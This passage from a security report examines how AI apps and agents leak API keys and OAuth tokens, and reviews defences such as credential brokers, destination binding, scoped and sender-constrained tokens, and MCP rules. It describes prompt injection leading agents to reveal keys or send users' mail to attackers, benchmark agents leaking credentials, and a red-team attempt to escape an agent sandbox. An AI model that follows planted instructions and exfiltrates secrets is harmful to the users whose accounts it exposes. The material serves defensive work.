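GitGuardian notes that the fall coincided with the release of a better model, Claude Sonnet 4.5. In its summary of the report, it also argues that the gap should not be read as "a simple tool failure", because a person decides whether to publish the code. That is a fair point about responsibility, but it doesn't help much when that person can't read the code. The figures also end in December 2025, before the 2026 incidents at AI startups, and cover only leaked secrets. They can't show whether an AI-written app checks who is requesting a row from its database, and Moltbook was exposed because it lacked that check.

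Evidence on that kind of mistake is harder to interpret. The study that found broken access control in 64 per cent of 200 AI-built apps gave no matching rate for apps written by hand. The skills study's figure for AI help with hardcoded credentials has the same gap. Outsiders usually can't tell how an app was made, and 9to5Mac concluded that nobody could say with certainty whether Firehound's apps came from AI tools.

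Some claims about AI-built apps are also hard to check. The security firm RedAccess reported sensitive data in apps built with tools such as Lovable and Base44. According to Axios' *AI vibe-coding apps leak sensitive data* (2026), Lovable and Base44 replied that RedAccess had not given them the apps' addresses, and Base44 added that the owners of two of the apps had made them public on purpose. Apps published on purpose are hard to distinguish from exposed ones with a scanner.

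AI tools probably increase exposures mainly by increasing the number of apps and letting people without security experience launch them. It is still unclear whether an AI-written app is more dangerous than one the same person would have written by hand.

### Small teams in a hurry

Speed was a visible factor in some incidents. LiteLLM had relaxed its approval rule to publish fixes faster. The attacker struck before dawn in California, when LiteLLM's staff were probably asleep.

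Small developers also often fail to act on warnings. In *1.4 Billion user records exposed by insecure Firebase instances*, MrBruh describes a December 2025 scan of popular Android apps that found readable user records in the databases of 11,126. MrBruh emailed the developers of 9,889 of these apps. About one email in six bounced, 21 developers replied, and 228 had fixed the fault a month later. Willison (2024) reports in *900 Sites, 125 million accounts, 1 vulnerability* that after a similar scan of 900 websites, 24 per cent of the owners whom researchers contacted shipped a fix.

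Developers sometimes take months to fix a flaw even after someone has explained it to them. 404 Media's *Multiple Hackers Warned Anti-Porn App Quittr About Security Issue for Months* reports that at least three people alerted the makers of Quittr, an app for men who want to stop watching pornography. One of them explained the missing access rules to a developer step by step. The makers fixed the problem months later, after journalists had asked about it several times.

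Moltbook was a tiny operation, yet it made the fastest well-documented repair in the table. Codeway, which claims 50 million users for its app, also needed only hours to make its repair. A small company has fewer people to ask before it changes a database rule. Its weakness seems to be in noticing problems, or in having someone to read incoming messages.

#### Whether better-resourced firms do better

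Firms with money and security staff make these mistakes too, which suggests that thin staffing is not the main cause. KrebsOnSecurity (2025) reports that a member of the technical staff at xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, left a key in public code on GitHub. The key gave access to at least 60 private models, some of which appeared to have been trained on data from SpaceX and Tesla. GitGuardian warned the employee on 2 March 2025, but the key still worked on 30 April, when GitGuardian contacted xAI's security team. The team asked it to file the report through the company's bug bounty programme. A few hours later the repository disappeared from GitHub, but KrebsOnSecurity does not report whether xAI cancelled the key.

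xAI is an imperfect test, because it was less than two years old at the time of the leak. It was young but very well funded, so the case counts against a lack of money as the cause and leaves haste as a possibility.

Credentials also leak from older firms. Red Hat, founded in the 1990s, sells software and consulting to large companies. GitGuardian reports that in October 2025 a criminal group copied 570 gigabytes from the system where Red Hat's consultants kept their code. The data included customers' keys and database logins, and the theft affected about 800 organisations. GitGuardian also found at least one hardcoded secret in 32.2 per cent of the private repositories it monitors, against 5.6 per cent of public ones. Rabbit kept its keys in private code too. The private repositories in GitGuardian's data probably belong mostly to companies that pay for monitoring, so having a security budget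 evidently doesn't stop companies from hardcoding secrets.

Large consumer apps have similar problems. The security firm CloudSEK found that 22 popular Android apps, with more than 500 million users combined, contained 32 Google keys that could access Gemini, according to ThaiCERT's *Hardcoded Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini AI Access* (2026).

No published study appears to compare AI startups with older firms directly. Gao and colleagues come closest, by counting user ratings. The median leaking app had 16 ratings, and 15 per cent had more than 1,000, including one with over 2.3 million. These figures cover only apps that leaked, so finding out whether small developers leak more often would require the same figures for apps that did not leak, along with the age and size of the companies behind both groups.

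### Old errors in new products

Most of the mistakes in these incidents predate the products. *Thousands of Android and iOS Apps Are Leaking Sensitive Data, Says Report* (Price, 2018) describes how the security company Appthority scanned apps that kept their data in Firebase. That scan is a useful baseline for the ones by MrBruh and Harry.

| Scan | Sample | Exposed data | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
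| Appthority, 2018 | Android apps storing data in Firebase | 2,446 of 27,227 | 9% |
| Appthority, 2018 | iPhone apps storing data in Firebase | 600 of 1,275 | 47% |
| MrBruh, December 2025 | Popular Android apps with Firebase settings | 11,126 of 800,000 | 1.4% |
| Harry, early 2026 | iPhone apps | 103 of 200 | 52% |

The Android rows don't prove an improvement, because many of MrBruh's 800,000 apps used Firebase only for usage statistics and had no user data to expose. The scan also checked for records under only one common name. But about half of the iPhone apps failed both times, including in 2018, before anyone was building apps with AI coding agents.

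Hardcoded secrets show the same pattern. Cybernews found them in 72 per cent of Android apps with AI features. In an earlier scan of 156,080 iPhone apps of all kinds, which NHI Mgmt Group summarises, it found them in 71 per cent. The one-point gap means nothing because the platforms differ, but the figures give no sign that AI apps are unusually likely to contain hardcoded secrets. In 2022, Cybernews found more than 124,000 strings that might expose data in about 33,000 Android apps, according to BetaNews' *Thousands of Android apps leak hard-coded secrets* (2022).

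Such errors last partly because developers copy them from official examples. *LM-Scout* describes Tappa, a kit for adding language models to phone keyboards, whose sample code places the key in the app. All 22 keyboard apps in the study that used Tappa had a hardcoded key that the researchers could exploit. GitGuardian found that popular guides for connecting agents to tools also tell users to paste keys into a settings file. An AI coding assistant that has learned from such examples could well repeat the error.

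Defaults and warnings matter too. Firebase's control panel warns developers whose rules let anyone read the data. MrBruh showed that it gave no such warning when the rules admit any signed-in user, which was apparently the fault at Chat & Ask AI. Google closed MrBruh's report in January 2026 as intended behaviour, replying that access is private by default, that some customers have good reasons for open rules, and that it emails owners weekly about both kinds of open rules. It also said it was considering adding the missing warning. Google can't know what each customer intends, but its weekly emails evidently don't work well, given how many databases MrBruh found open.

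Old mistakes exposed most of the data stores, but some parts of the record are new. Google told developers for over a decade that keys like those for Maps were not secrets, so developers whose Maps keys later gave access to Gemini had only followed its advice, according to SecurityWeek's *Google API Keys in Android Apps Expose Gemini Endpoints to Unauthorized Access*. AI products also collect more data than earlier apps did, and some of it is more sensitive. An open database behind a recipe app in 2018 might have held email addresses, whereas the one behind Chat & Ask AI held conversations about suicide.

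### What the law requires after an exposure

Whether a company must disclose a leak depends mostly on whether the leak included personal data. Under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company that learns of a personal data breach has 72 hours to notify its national data protection authority, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk. If the risk to people is high, it must also tell them without undue delay. A supplier that handles data for another company, as Composio does, must inform that company, which then has to decide whether its own users need to be told.

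The 72 hours begin when the company becomes aware of the breach, which European regulators interpret as being reasonably certain that personal data is affected. A regulator could ask whether Context.ai, which knew of its intruder in March, should have recognised the theft of tokens before April. A stolen provider key is not personal data in itself, so a company that loses only such keys may not have to give notice under the GDPR. But Rabbit's ElevenLabs key also gave access to users' past replies, so losing it could be a breach of personal data.

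The EU's Cyber Resilience Act covers the security of products, whether or not personal data is involved. Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU have had to report severe security incidents and vulnerabilities that attackers are actively exploiting. They must send a first warning within 24 hours and a fuller report within 72 hours, and must inform affected users. Severe incidents include those that put malicious code into a product, which closely matches what happened with LiteLLM's October release. The Act largely excludes services that run only on a website, so it probably would not cover a product like Moltbook. Small companies, including many startups, can't be fined for missing the 24-hour deadline. The Act's design rules, which include a requirement for secure default settings, do not apply until December 2027.

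The United States has no general federal breach notification law, but every state has its own. These laws usually list the kinds of data they cover. California's list includes a name together with an identity number, bank details or medical information, and an email address together with a password that opens an online account. Since January 2026 companies have had 30 days to notify Californians of a breach. It is unclear whether an OAuth token counts as a password under such a law, even though it can open the same mailbox. A leaked chat history isn't covered merely because it is private, though it might be if it includes, say, a named user's medical condition.

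Regulators have fined at least one AI company after a leak. In March 2023 a bug showed some ChatGPT users other people's chat titles and payment details. South Korea's privacy regulator fined OpenAI 3.6 million won, less than $3,000, for failing to report the leak within 24 hours. In December 2024 Italy's data protection authority fined the company €15 million for several violations, including failing to report the same leak. OpenAI called that fine disproportionate and said it would appeal. No regulator appears to have announced a penalty against Rabbit, Moltbook, Codeway, Context.ai or OpenCode over their exposures.

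## Keeping secrets out of the agent's reach

Breach-notice laws apply once something has leaked. Many of the leaks happened because an agent, or a program it ran, held a secret that it only needed to use. A credential broker keeps the secret and adds it to the agent's outgoing requests, so an agent could upload Dana's invoices without having her bookkeeping key.

### One request through a broker

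Brokers differ in their details, but a request typically goes like this.

1. Dana types the key into a form that sends it to the broker, so it never enters the chat. The broker saves it under the name "bookkeeping", along with the service's web address and the part of a request where the service expects the key.
2. The agent asks to upload an invoice through the "bookkeeping" connection. It supplies the invoice but no key.
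3. The broker checks that the request is going to the saved address. It may also check the kind of request, for example allowing uploads but not deletions.
4. The broker adds the key and sends the request. It does this outside the agent's process, in a place that the agent's programs can't read.
5. The broker removes any copy of the key from the reply and passes the rest to the agent.

Some brokers give the agent a placeholder instead of a connection name. The agent's programs use this meaningless string as the key, and the broker replaces it with the real key as the request leaves. Most existing programs work unchanged, but Anthropic's *Authenticate with vaults* lists some exceptions: a program that checks the key's format at start-up may reject the placeholder, and one that uses the key to compute a signature will send a wrong signature.

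To make the swap, the broker has to read requests that are normally encrypted all the way to the service. The agent's encrypted connection therefore ends at the broker, which opens a second one to the service. As a result, the broker sees Dana's invoices as well as her key.

### What changes for a thief

Storing a key in an environment variable instead of pasting it into a prompt keeps it out of the conversation until something prints it, but every program the agent starts can read it.

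| Where the key is | Can the agent's programs read it? | What a successful prompt injection can get |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Yes, if the agent uses it in a command | The key |
| Environment variable | Yes | The key |
| Broker | No | Requests to the allowed services while the attacker controls the agent |

The difference in the last column is large because a stolen key works from the thief's own computer until someone revokes it, whereas an attacker who has only misled the agent loses access when the agent stops. *Caging the Agents* (2026) describes a healthcare design that puts a small broker beside each agent, so an attacker who takes over the agent can send requests through the broker but doesn't get the raw keys.

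Jin, Guo and Cheung (2026) measured the effect in *CapSeal* with a broker they had built. When a prompt tried to make the agent reveal its API key, the two systems that gave the agent the key leaked it in every trial. The system with the broker never did, because its agent had no key to reveal. In a separate test of misuse, none of the three systems made an unauthorised request, so the test can't show that the broker prevents misuse. The broker added about 0.15 milliseconds to a web request on a local machine. A broker on another company's servers would add a trip across the network.

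### Destination binding

If a broker skipped the check in step 3, a planted instruction could make the agent send a request to an attacker's server, and the broker would add the key to that request. Destination binding prevents this by tying each secret to the addresses that may receive it. Opik's settings page and OpenClaw's control panel lacked this protection, so they sent a saved secret to an address an attacker had chosen.

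The broker has to take the address from the connection itself, because a misled agent may report the wrong one. Ganesan (2026), in *Agent Authenticator*, compares this to passkeys, the login keys that replace passwords on many sites. The browser determines which site a passkey may be used for, so the user can't be tricked into using it elsewhere. Ganesan proposes a similar system for agents but has not built a full version.

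Asking the model to be careful is a weaker protection. In *CredLeakBench* (2026), a test of seven models, agents disclosed credentials to illegitimate destinations, even when they were only monitoring an inbox and no user had asked them to log in anywhere. Restrictive instructions reduced leaks, partly by making agents less willing to act. Explicit destination checks reduced leaks and also helped agents complete legitimate tasks.

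How well a binding protects a secret depends on how it is enforced. OpenClaw matches exact host names, with no wildcards, and checks each redirected request again, because an allowed site could forward the agent to one that isn't. *Tracekit Box* (Ghosh, 2026) describes a sandbox that looks up a site's IP address once and connects to the address it has checked, so an attacker can't point the name at a different machine between the check and the connection.

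#### When the right address still leaks the key

Suppose the broker also holds the key to Dana's note-taking service, and a planted instruction tells the agent to create a public note containing the placeholder. The request goes to the correct destination, but if the broker replaces placeholders anywhere in a request, it will put the real key into the note, where anyone can read it.

Most services expect the key in a header, one of the labelled lines that precede a request's content, so a broker can refuse to put it anywhere else. Ghosh's sandbox replaces the placeholder in a single header and blocks it everywhere else in traffic it can read. Anthropic lets developers restrict the replacement to headers, but by default it applies to both headers and content. OpenClaw's proxy replaces placeholders in addresses, headers and content, and OpenClaw acknowledges that an allowed site may send a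 credential back to the agent.

Filtering the reply catches some of these leaks. Novita, which rents sandboxes to developers, tries to replace any real secret in a reply with its placeholder. Ghosh's sandbox also looks for the secret in several encoded forms. But a filter can only find secrets the broker already has, so it misses a new session token that the agent receives by logging in with a stored key. Anthropic doesn't filter replies this way, and warns that such a token reaches the agent unredacted. It advises developers to do the login themselves and store the resulting token in the vault.

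### The Corvic experiment

In *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary*, Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues (2026) tested Corvic Security Vault, a working commercial broker, on 27 September 2026. All five authors work for Corvic AI, which makes the broker.

They start from a chain of five stages by which an agent's secret does harm.

1. **Introduction:** someone puts a reusable secret into a message, prompt, settings file or piece of code.
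2. **Propagation:** conversation history, logs, memory, generated code and error messages copy it.
3. **Trigger:** a prompt injection, a malicious tool or an ordinary model error leads to disclosure or misuse.
4. **Execution:** a token with broad permissions allows the harmful request.
5. **Persistence:** a long-lived bearer token keeps working outside the original agent.

Kenney and colleagues argue that a broker can eliminate the introduction and propagation stages, because neither the model nor its programs can see the secret. They accept that this doesn't solve execution or persistence.

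#### What the researchers checked

The researchers claimed four properties for the vault. Code run by the agent can't read the secret, and the vault attaches the secret only to requests for its configured address. The sandbox has no cloud login of its own that could stand in for the vault. The company manages each connection's state centrally, without displaying the secret.

They ran two experiments in the product's sandbox, one connected only to GitHub and the other only to FRED, the economic data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. They wrote down the expected result of each probe in advance.

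| Area | Probes | Passed |
|---|---|---|
| Adding the secret only for the configured address | 5 | 5 |
| Environment variables | 2 | 2 |
| Files | 2 | 2 |
| Unrelated sites | 2 | 2 |
| Visibility of the secret to the calling program | 2 | 2 |
| Cloud login services | 2 | 2 |
| Working connection | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **16** | **16** |

In the GitHub experiment, the program sent a request with no login, and GitHub replied with the identity of the connected account, so the vault had added the credential somewhere the program couldn't see. None of the sandbox's 20 environment variables looked like a secret, and none of the 12 usual locations for credential files existed. Requests to echo services, which return whatever they receive, came back with no login. OpenAI's service rejected a request for lack of a login, so the vault had not sent it GitHub's credential. Requests to the addresses where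 programs on rented servers can collect cloud logins timed out after six seconds.

These are sensible tests, but none of the reported probes appears to cover the fourth property, central management.

#### The connection that failed

The FRED connection failed because the vault was set to send its stored key in a header, but FRED requires the key in the web address. FRED returned a message that the key was missing, and nothing leaked. The researchers scored whether a connection worked separately from whether it was secure, so this failure is not among the 16 results. They conclude, fairly, that storing keys centrally doesn't ensure that each connection is set up correctly.

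The failure also weakens some of the passing results. Kenney and colleagues note that a test for leaks means little unless another test shows that the system is working. The FRED experiment had no successful login to confirm that the vault was adding a key at all, so the echo services may have shown no leak for some reason other than destination binding. The GitHub experiment is better evidence because the same connection logged in to GitHub and sent no credential to the other sites.

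#### What they did not test

The researchers call the study a small functional check, not a certification. They did not test redirects, changes to a site's IP address during a request, the capture of OAuth refresh tokens, browser tools, or an attack on one of the configured services. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts its secrets, how it separates customers, or whether its logs are complete. They say the most valuable next step is to run a standard set of prompt injection attacks against an agent using the vault, which they did not do.

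### What a broker leaves unfixed

Kenney and colleagues also scored eight threats before and after adding the vault, multiplying likelihood by impact, each rated from 1 to 5. The scores are the authors' judgements, so they are useful for ranking the threats but don't measure how much safer anyone became.

| Threat | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Secret pasted into a prompt | 25 | 4 |
| Prompt injection through content the agent reads | 25 | 12 |
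| Secret sent to the wrong site | 20 | 4 |
| Secret found in the agent's environment | 20 | 4 |
| Connection with too many permissions | 20 | 15 |
| Reuse of a long-lived token | 20 | 8 |
| Secret in logs or error messages | 16 | 8 |
| Wrongly configured connection | 9 | 6 |

The drop from 25 to 4 for pasted secrets assumes that people stop pasting them. A vault can't stop Dana from pasting a key into the chat. The authors separately recommend software that detects keys in chat messages and offers a connection instead.

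The score for a connection with too many permissions has the smallest drop, from 20 to 15, because the agent can still delete files with a token kept in a vault if the token allows it. Prompt injection stays at 12 because the agent can misuse a secret without holding it. If the agent follows instructions planted in an invoice to send Dana's messages to a stranger, the broker adds her token to the request because Google is an allowed address, and the stranger gets the messages without ever seeing the token.

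Limiting the agent to a few sites doesn't fully solve this, because an attacker can have an account on an allowed site. The agent could copy Dana's mail into a Google Drive document and share it with the attacker. OpenAI warns developers who use its hosted shell, where a model can run commands, to allow only sites that attackers can't use to receive stolen data. That excludes most services where people share files or messages.

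A broker can also check the request itself. The one built by Jin and colleagues can limit an agent to a particular kind of request at a particular address, with content in an approved format. Dana's broker could let the agent search mail and create events but refuse to send mail, even if her token permits sending. This works well for narrow jobs. If she wants the assistant to forward invoices to her accountant, the broker needs a list of permitted recipients or has to ask her each time. Kenney and colleagues recommend human approval for transfers, deletions and publication, along with narrower permissions on the token itself.

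### A copied store and live control of the broker

A broker that holds thousands of people's secrets is worth attacking. Hartman (2026) calls the part of the broker that handles credentials the highest-value target in the design in *Credential Broker for Agents (CB4A)*, a proposal to the body that develops internet standards. He cites the March compromise of LiteLLM as an example of the harm that pooling keys can cause. Ganesan adds that secrets in a vault are still bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them.

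How much an attacker gets depends on whether they copy the broker's database or take control of the running broker. Encryption protects a copied database only if a separate service holds the decryption key. That service can be a hardware security module, a device that decrypts entries on request and never releases its key. Hartman recommends storing credentials this way in larger deployments.

Keeping keys in a separate service helps much less once an intruder can run code inside the broker, because the key service can't easily tell the intruder's requests from the broker's own. The intruder at Composio had this kind of control.

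Suppose a broker holds refresh tokens for 10,000 users, and 2,000 of those users have agents that check their mail every hour. The broker decrypts those 2,000 tokens hourly, so an intruder inside it can collect them all within an hour without making any unusual requests. To get the other 8,000, he has to ask the key service to decrypt tokens that nobody is using. If the key service allows 2,500 decryptions an hour, he can get at most 500 extra tokens an hour and needs 16 hours for the rest. That leaves time for an alarm to work, and the vendor could have avoided this part of the loss by revoking the unused grants.

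| What the attacker has | Decryption key stored beside the data | Decryption key held separately |
|---|---|---|
| A copy of the database | All secrets | Nothing readable |
| Control of the running broker | All secrets | Secrets in current use, plus any that the key service decrypts for him |
| Permission to send requests through the broker | Use of the connections, but no secrets | Use of the connections, but no secrets |

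The last row covers an attacker who never enters the broker. In June 2026 Anthropic warned that anyone with an API key for a customer's workspace could use the vaults in that workspace. If Dana's vendor kept all its users' vaults in one workspace, a thief with that key could start an agent session connected to her accounts. He wouldn't see her tokens, but while the key worked he could get into mailboxes as well as run up a bill. Revoking the key should stop him from starting more sessions.

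#### Splitting the broker, or leaving the key with the user

Hartman proposes dividing the broker in two. The first part decides whether to allow a request and never handles secrets. The second handles secrets and acts only on signed decisions from the first. An intruder who controls the first part can approve requests but can't read credentials, while one who controls the second can read each credential as the broker uses it. Hartman says this second exposure can't be removed in his preferred design, in which the broker uses the stored credential to get a short-lived token for the agent.

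Encrypting secrets so that only the user can decrypt them would reduce the exposure, because an attacker who breached the company's servers couldn't read them. But the agent couldn't use a secret until the user unlocked it, so this wouldn't work for an assistant that runs overnight, as Dana's does.

This objection to brokers is weaker for a vendor that already stores refresh tokens. Its token store is valuable to attackers with or without a broker, and running its own broker moves the tokens away from the programs that process strangers' text. An outside broker shared by many vendors, like Composio, is a bigger risk.

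### Brokers available in late 2026

Most brokers are components for developers, so Dana can't choose one or easily tell whether her vendor uses one. Anthropic's vaults, still in beta, are for products built on its Managed Agents service, which runs agents on Anthropic's servers. OpenAI lets developers who use its hosted containers attach a secret to a single domain. E2B, which also rents sandboxes, adds stored secrets to requests after they leave the sandbox. According to Docker's *Manage credentials*, its sandboxes for agents use a proxy on the developer's own computer. Infisical's *How Agent Vault Works* describes a vault that a team can share among its agents.

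Consumers can use two products. One is OpenClaw's proxy, which is off by default and covers only commands that OpenClaw runs directly on the user's machine. Commands in OpenClaw's sandbox get neither the placeholders nor access to the stored secrets. Users therefore have to choose between the proxy and the sandbox for each command, and commands outside the sandbox could probably open the unencrypted secret store directly. Hartman lists this kind of bypass among the main threats to any broker and recommends making the stored credentials inaccessible to the agent.

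The other is 1Password for Claude, which the password manager launched on 16 July 2026. SiliconANGLE's *1Password brings secure credential access to Anthropic's Claude* (2026) explains that people previously had to paste their logins into the agent's context or sign in by hand at each step. Now, when Claude requests a login, 1Password's desktop app shows the user the request. If the user approves, 1Password's browser extension fills in the password, but only on a page that matches the site saved with it. Claude stops reading the page until the extension has submitted the form. If the login fails, the extension clears the password before Claude resumes reading the page.

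1Password encrypts the login as it passes between 1Password's own programs and keeps it off the company's servers. An encrypted copy stays in the browser's memory for at most nine hours. The company acknowledges that malware running as the user can interfere with these protections, so this broker is not a reliable defence against an infostealer. The broker also doesn't control what Claude does after signing in, and a password, unlike an OAuth grant, has no scope to limit Claude's actions.

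| Broker | Where it adds the secret | Limit its maker describes |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's vaults | Headers, and content unless the developer excludes it | New tokens in replies reach the agent |
| E2B | Headers, for named hosts | Encrypted web requests only |
| Novita | Headers | Filters replies only in supported formats |
| Docker | The login header | Keeps the secret outside only while the proxy manages it |
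| OpenClaw | Addresses, headers and content | An allowed site may return the secret |
| 1Password for Claude | The login page | No control over the agent after sign-in |

#### Independent tests

These descriptions come from the makers, with little outside evidence to check them against. Kenney and colleagues tested their own company's product, and Jin and colleagues tested their own prototype. There appears to be no published independent test of 1Password for Claude.

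Anthropic's service has had the most outside scrutiny. In April 2026 the security company Pluto Security (2026) ran agents on it and tried to get past its controls from inside the sandbox. The researchers removed the settings that send traffic through Anthropic's proxy, tried to connect directly to the internet, and tried to reuse one sandbox's proxy credential in another, but all of these attempts failed. They called the vault the platform's strongest security property, but they relied on Anthropic's description of its design and didn't report trying to extract a stored secret. They did confirm that the agent can read any secret a developer leaves in its prompt, files or environment variables.

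In *How Secure Are Claude Managed Agents?*, an engineer writing as hi120ki also concluded that code in the sandbox cannot reach credentials. But the engineer reports that the service embeds the token for a code repository in the local Git settings. In ordinary Git, a program in the sandbox could read those settings, so the conclusion depends on how Anthropic built this part.

Pluto Security also found that, by default, the service let all eight built-in tools run without approval and let the agent connect to any site. Tools from outside suppliers did require approval. A vendor that kept these defaults would have protected Dana's token, but the agent could still have sent the text of her mail anywhere on the internet.

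## Limiting what a stolen token can do

A broker keeps a token away from the agent, but an intruder who takes control of the broker can still collect it. What he can do with it depends on the terms that the issuing service set. Some services write these terms into the token itself and sign it, while others issue a random string and look up the terms whenever it comes back. A token for Dana's assistant might have these terms, in simplified form:

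```json
{
  "sub": "dana",
  "act": "invoice-assistant",
  "scope": "calendar.events.create",
  "aud": "calendar-service",
  "exp": "10:00 today",
  "cnf": "fingerprint of the assistant's public key"
}
```

The token's fields specify the user, the program acting for her, the permitted action, the service where the token works, the expiry time, and the key the holder must prove it has. A bearer token lacks the last field.

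### Scope

A narrow scope limits what a thief can do as soon as a token is stolen, even if nobody notices the theft. It would have mattered most at LiteLLM, where a GitHub token that could only propose changes would not have let the attacker publish a release.

Google advises apps to request each scope only when a feature needs it. It also lets users accept some scopes and refuse others, and the app then has to switch off the features that need the refused ones.

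### Lifetime and refresh-token rotation

The UK Ministry of Justice's *Token Lifetime Policy* sets access tokens for its staff systems to last one hour. The ministry explains that if someone stole an eight-hour token, it could not end the session until the eight hours had passed. Developers who need longer access have to use refresh tokens, so the one-hour lifetime protects little if a thief can also copy the refresh token.

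Refresh-token rotation makes a copied refresh token easier to detect.

1. A thief copies refresh token A from the vendor's store.
2. That night the vendor's server uses A. The service returns an access token and a new refresh token, B, and cancels A.
3. The thief tries A. The service recognises a token that it has already replaced, so two parties must have held it, and it cancels B as well.
4. Dana has to reconnect her account, and the thief has nothing that works.

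If the thief uses A first, he gets B, and the vendor's later attempt to use A triggers the alarm. But if Dana stopped using the product in the spring, the vendor may never try A again, and the thief can keep renewing unnoticed. Rotation therefore does little to protect former users whose grants accumulate in a vendor's store, so the vendor still has to revoke unused grants.

Microsoft issues a new refresh token at every use but does not revoke the old one, so the alarm in step 3 never goes off. Its refresh tokens last 90 days by default, or 24 hours for apps that run entirely in a browser. An agent or a thief who renews every night never reaches the 90-day limit.

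Expiry would help with provider keys and platform tokens too. LiteLLM's leaked master key stayed valid for 136 days, until the attacker used it. With a 30-day lifetime, it would have expired in June.

### Destination

An OAuth extension called resource indicators ties a token to one service. The client names the service where it will use the token, the issuer writes that name into the token, and every other service should reject the token.

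Naming the destination in a token protects against a dishonest or hacked recipient. Suppose Dana's assistant also connects to a recipe tool, and both the tool and her calendar accept tokens from the same issuer. If the token didn't name its destination, the tool's operator could take the token he receives and present it to the calendar. This field differs from a broker's destination binding, which controls where a secret is sent rather than where it works.

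Resource indicators would not have stopped the large thefts at Context.ai or Salesloft, because the thieves used each token at the service it was meant for. Resource indicators matter more as agents connect to many small tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues, 2026) cites a count of 177,436 agent tools created between November 2024 and February 2026.

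Limiting access tokens this way does not limit the refresh token used to get them. Microsoft's refresh tokens are not tied to one service, so an app can use one to get access tokens for every service the user has allowed it to use. If Dana had approved mail, files and calendar, a thief with the refresh token and the app's own credentials could open all three.

### Proof of possession

A sender-constrained token works only if whoever presents it can prove they hold the private key of the client it was issued to. The usual method on the web is DPoP, defined in *OAuth 2.0 Demonstrating Proof of Possession (DPoP)*, a standard published by the IETF, which develops internet standards. Google's *DPoP Adoption Guide* shows how to apply it.

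1. The vendor's server generates a pair of keys, one public and one private.
2. When it trades Dana's authorization code for tokens, it attaches a short signed message containing the public key, the type and address of the request, the time and a unique ID. Google ties the refresh token to that key.
3. At each renewal the server signs a new message. It also includes a nonce, a value that Google supplied in an earlier reply and that soon expires.
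4. Google checks the signature against the key tied to the token, and refuses the renewal if they don't match or the nonce is out of date.

A thief who finds the refresh token in a stolen backup, a log or a model's prompt can't sign the message. Copying an old signed message doesn't help, because its nonce expires.

Using Google's ordinary refresh tokens already requires the product's client secret. But the vendor sends that secret with every renewal, so its program must be able to read it. The private key never has to leave the vendor, so the vendor can keep it in a hardware module that signs messages on request. If the key is stored in a file beside the token, as it was in the OpenClaw folder stolen in February 2026, a thief gets both.

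Google's access tokens remain bearer tokens that last about an hour, even for apps that use DPoP. Keycloak (2025), an open-source login server, also lets its operators bind only refresh tokens. *Separating DPoP Bindings for Access and Refresh Tokens* (Rosomakho and Weith, 2025) proposes a different key for each kind of token, since the two often sit in different places. A vendor could then keep the refresh key in hardware and give each agent program its own key for access tokens.

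Microsoft has concentrated on its own services and on users' devices. Its Token Protection feature lets an organisation accept only sign-in tokens that Microsoft has tied to a registered device. This doesn't protect the grants a vendor stores on its server, because the server is not one of the user's devices. Enforcing the feature also locks out software that doesn't support it, including Apple's Mail and Calendar apps, according to Microsoft's *Token Protection Deployment Guide*. According to Microsoft's *Proof-of-Possession (PoP) tokens*, the company has a ready-made validator for these tokens in its own services but none for other developers' services.

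### A record of who acts for whom

When an agent uses a user's token, the receiving service often can't distinguish the agent from the user. South calls this impersonation and recommends delegation, in which the token identifies both the user and the agent.

OAuth's token exchange standard lets an assistant's server trade a user's token for a more limited one. If Dana's assistant passes a job to a separate booking agent, for example, the new token can permit only the booking and name Dana as the user and the booking agent as the actor. The log then shows which program acted, and the service can cut off that program without interrupting Dana's own session.

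Identifying the agent in a token lets a service treat agents differently from people, though a thief can still use the token. The intruder at Composio used employees' Gmail tokens to obtain login links. A mail service that knew a request came from an agent could withhold such links. Microsoft already restricts what agents can do. According to its *Agent Identities, Blueprints, and Users* (2026), separate identities for agents became generally available on 1 May, and agents cannot hold permissions to create more agent identities or manage other applications.

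Tokens are harder to limit when agents pass work along a chain. *Overlaying Governance* (Ibrahim and Li, 2026) describes a coding agent that hands work to a ticketing agent. This handoff would need one token nested inside another, with contents fixed when the issuer created them. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) surveys designs in which each agent can add limits to a token before passing it on but can't remove any. A token stolen from the last agent in such a chain can therefore do the least.

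### Revocation

The issuer can cancel a refresh token immediately because it handles every renewal. An access token that contains its own terms is harder to revoke, since a mail service may check only the token's signature and expiry time. Revoking a grant therefore takes full effect within one access-token lifetime.

A vendor that suspects a theft can also replace its client secret. Stolen refresh tokens then stop working for a thief who has only the old secret, while users stay connected. This gives the vendor time to revoke the grants properly, but it works only after the intruder has left the servers, because otherwise he can read the new secret too.

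### What the Model Context Protocol requires

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a standard for connecting agents to outside tools and data. A program that offers tools this way is an MCP server. The table combines the rules in the Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) and *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026), both from the July 2026 revision. WorkOS (2026), which sells login software, describes that revision as current in September.

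| Property | Rule |
|---|---|
| Any authorization at all | Optional |
| Scope | Clients should request only what they need |
| Access-token lifetime | Should be short, with no figure |
| Refresh-token rotation | Required only for public clients, which can't keep a client secret |
| Destination | Clients must name the server, and servers must refuse tokens meant for others |
| Proof of possession | Not required, and access tokens travel as bearer tokens |

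The rule on destinations is the strictest, but WorkOS reports that developers still widely omit both parts of it. The client must name the server even if the issuer doesn't support the feature, in which case the token may not be limited to that server. The rule on rotation doesn't cover the large stores of grants on vendors' servers, because those servers usually count as able to keep a secret. MCP servers on the user's computer get their secrets from the environment, where other programs can often read them.

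The rules for adding permissions also let them accumulate. If a token lacks a scope that a request requires, the server replies with the missing scope, and the client asks for a new token covering it and all the earlier ones. This spares the user repeated prompts, but an assistant that edited one file in March may still have permission to edit files in December unless someone narrows the grant.

MCP forbids a server to pass Dana's token on to another service. A server that reads her mail must therefore get its own token from Google and store it, which creates another collection of grants. South notes that developers have mostly built this second connection in their own ways. According to Tigera's *MCP’s Auth Hardening*, the protocol also leaves agent identity, delegation, checks on each request and auditing to the people who run the servers. Tigera sells security products, but the published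 rules support this claim.

### What Google, Microsoft and GitHub offer outside apps

The GitHub column describes GitHub's rules as of 2025. GitHub has an older kind of connection, the OAuth app, and a newer one, the GitHub App, which lets users choose which repositories it can access.

| Property | Google | Microsoft | GitHub |
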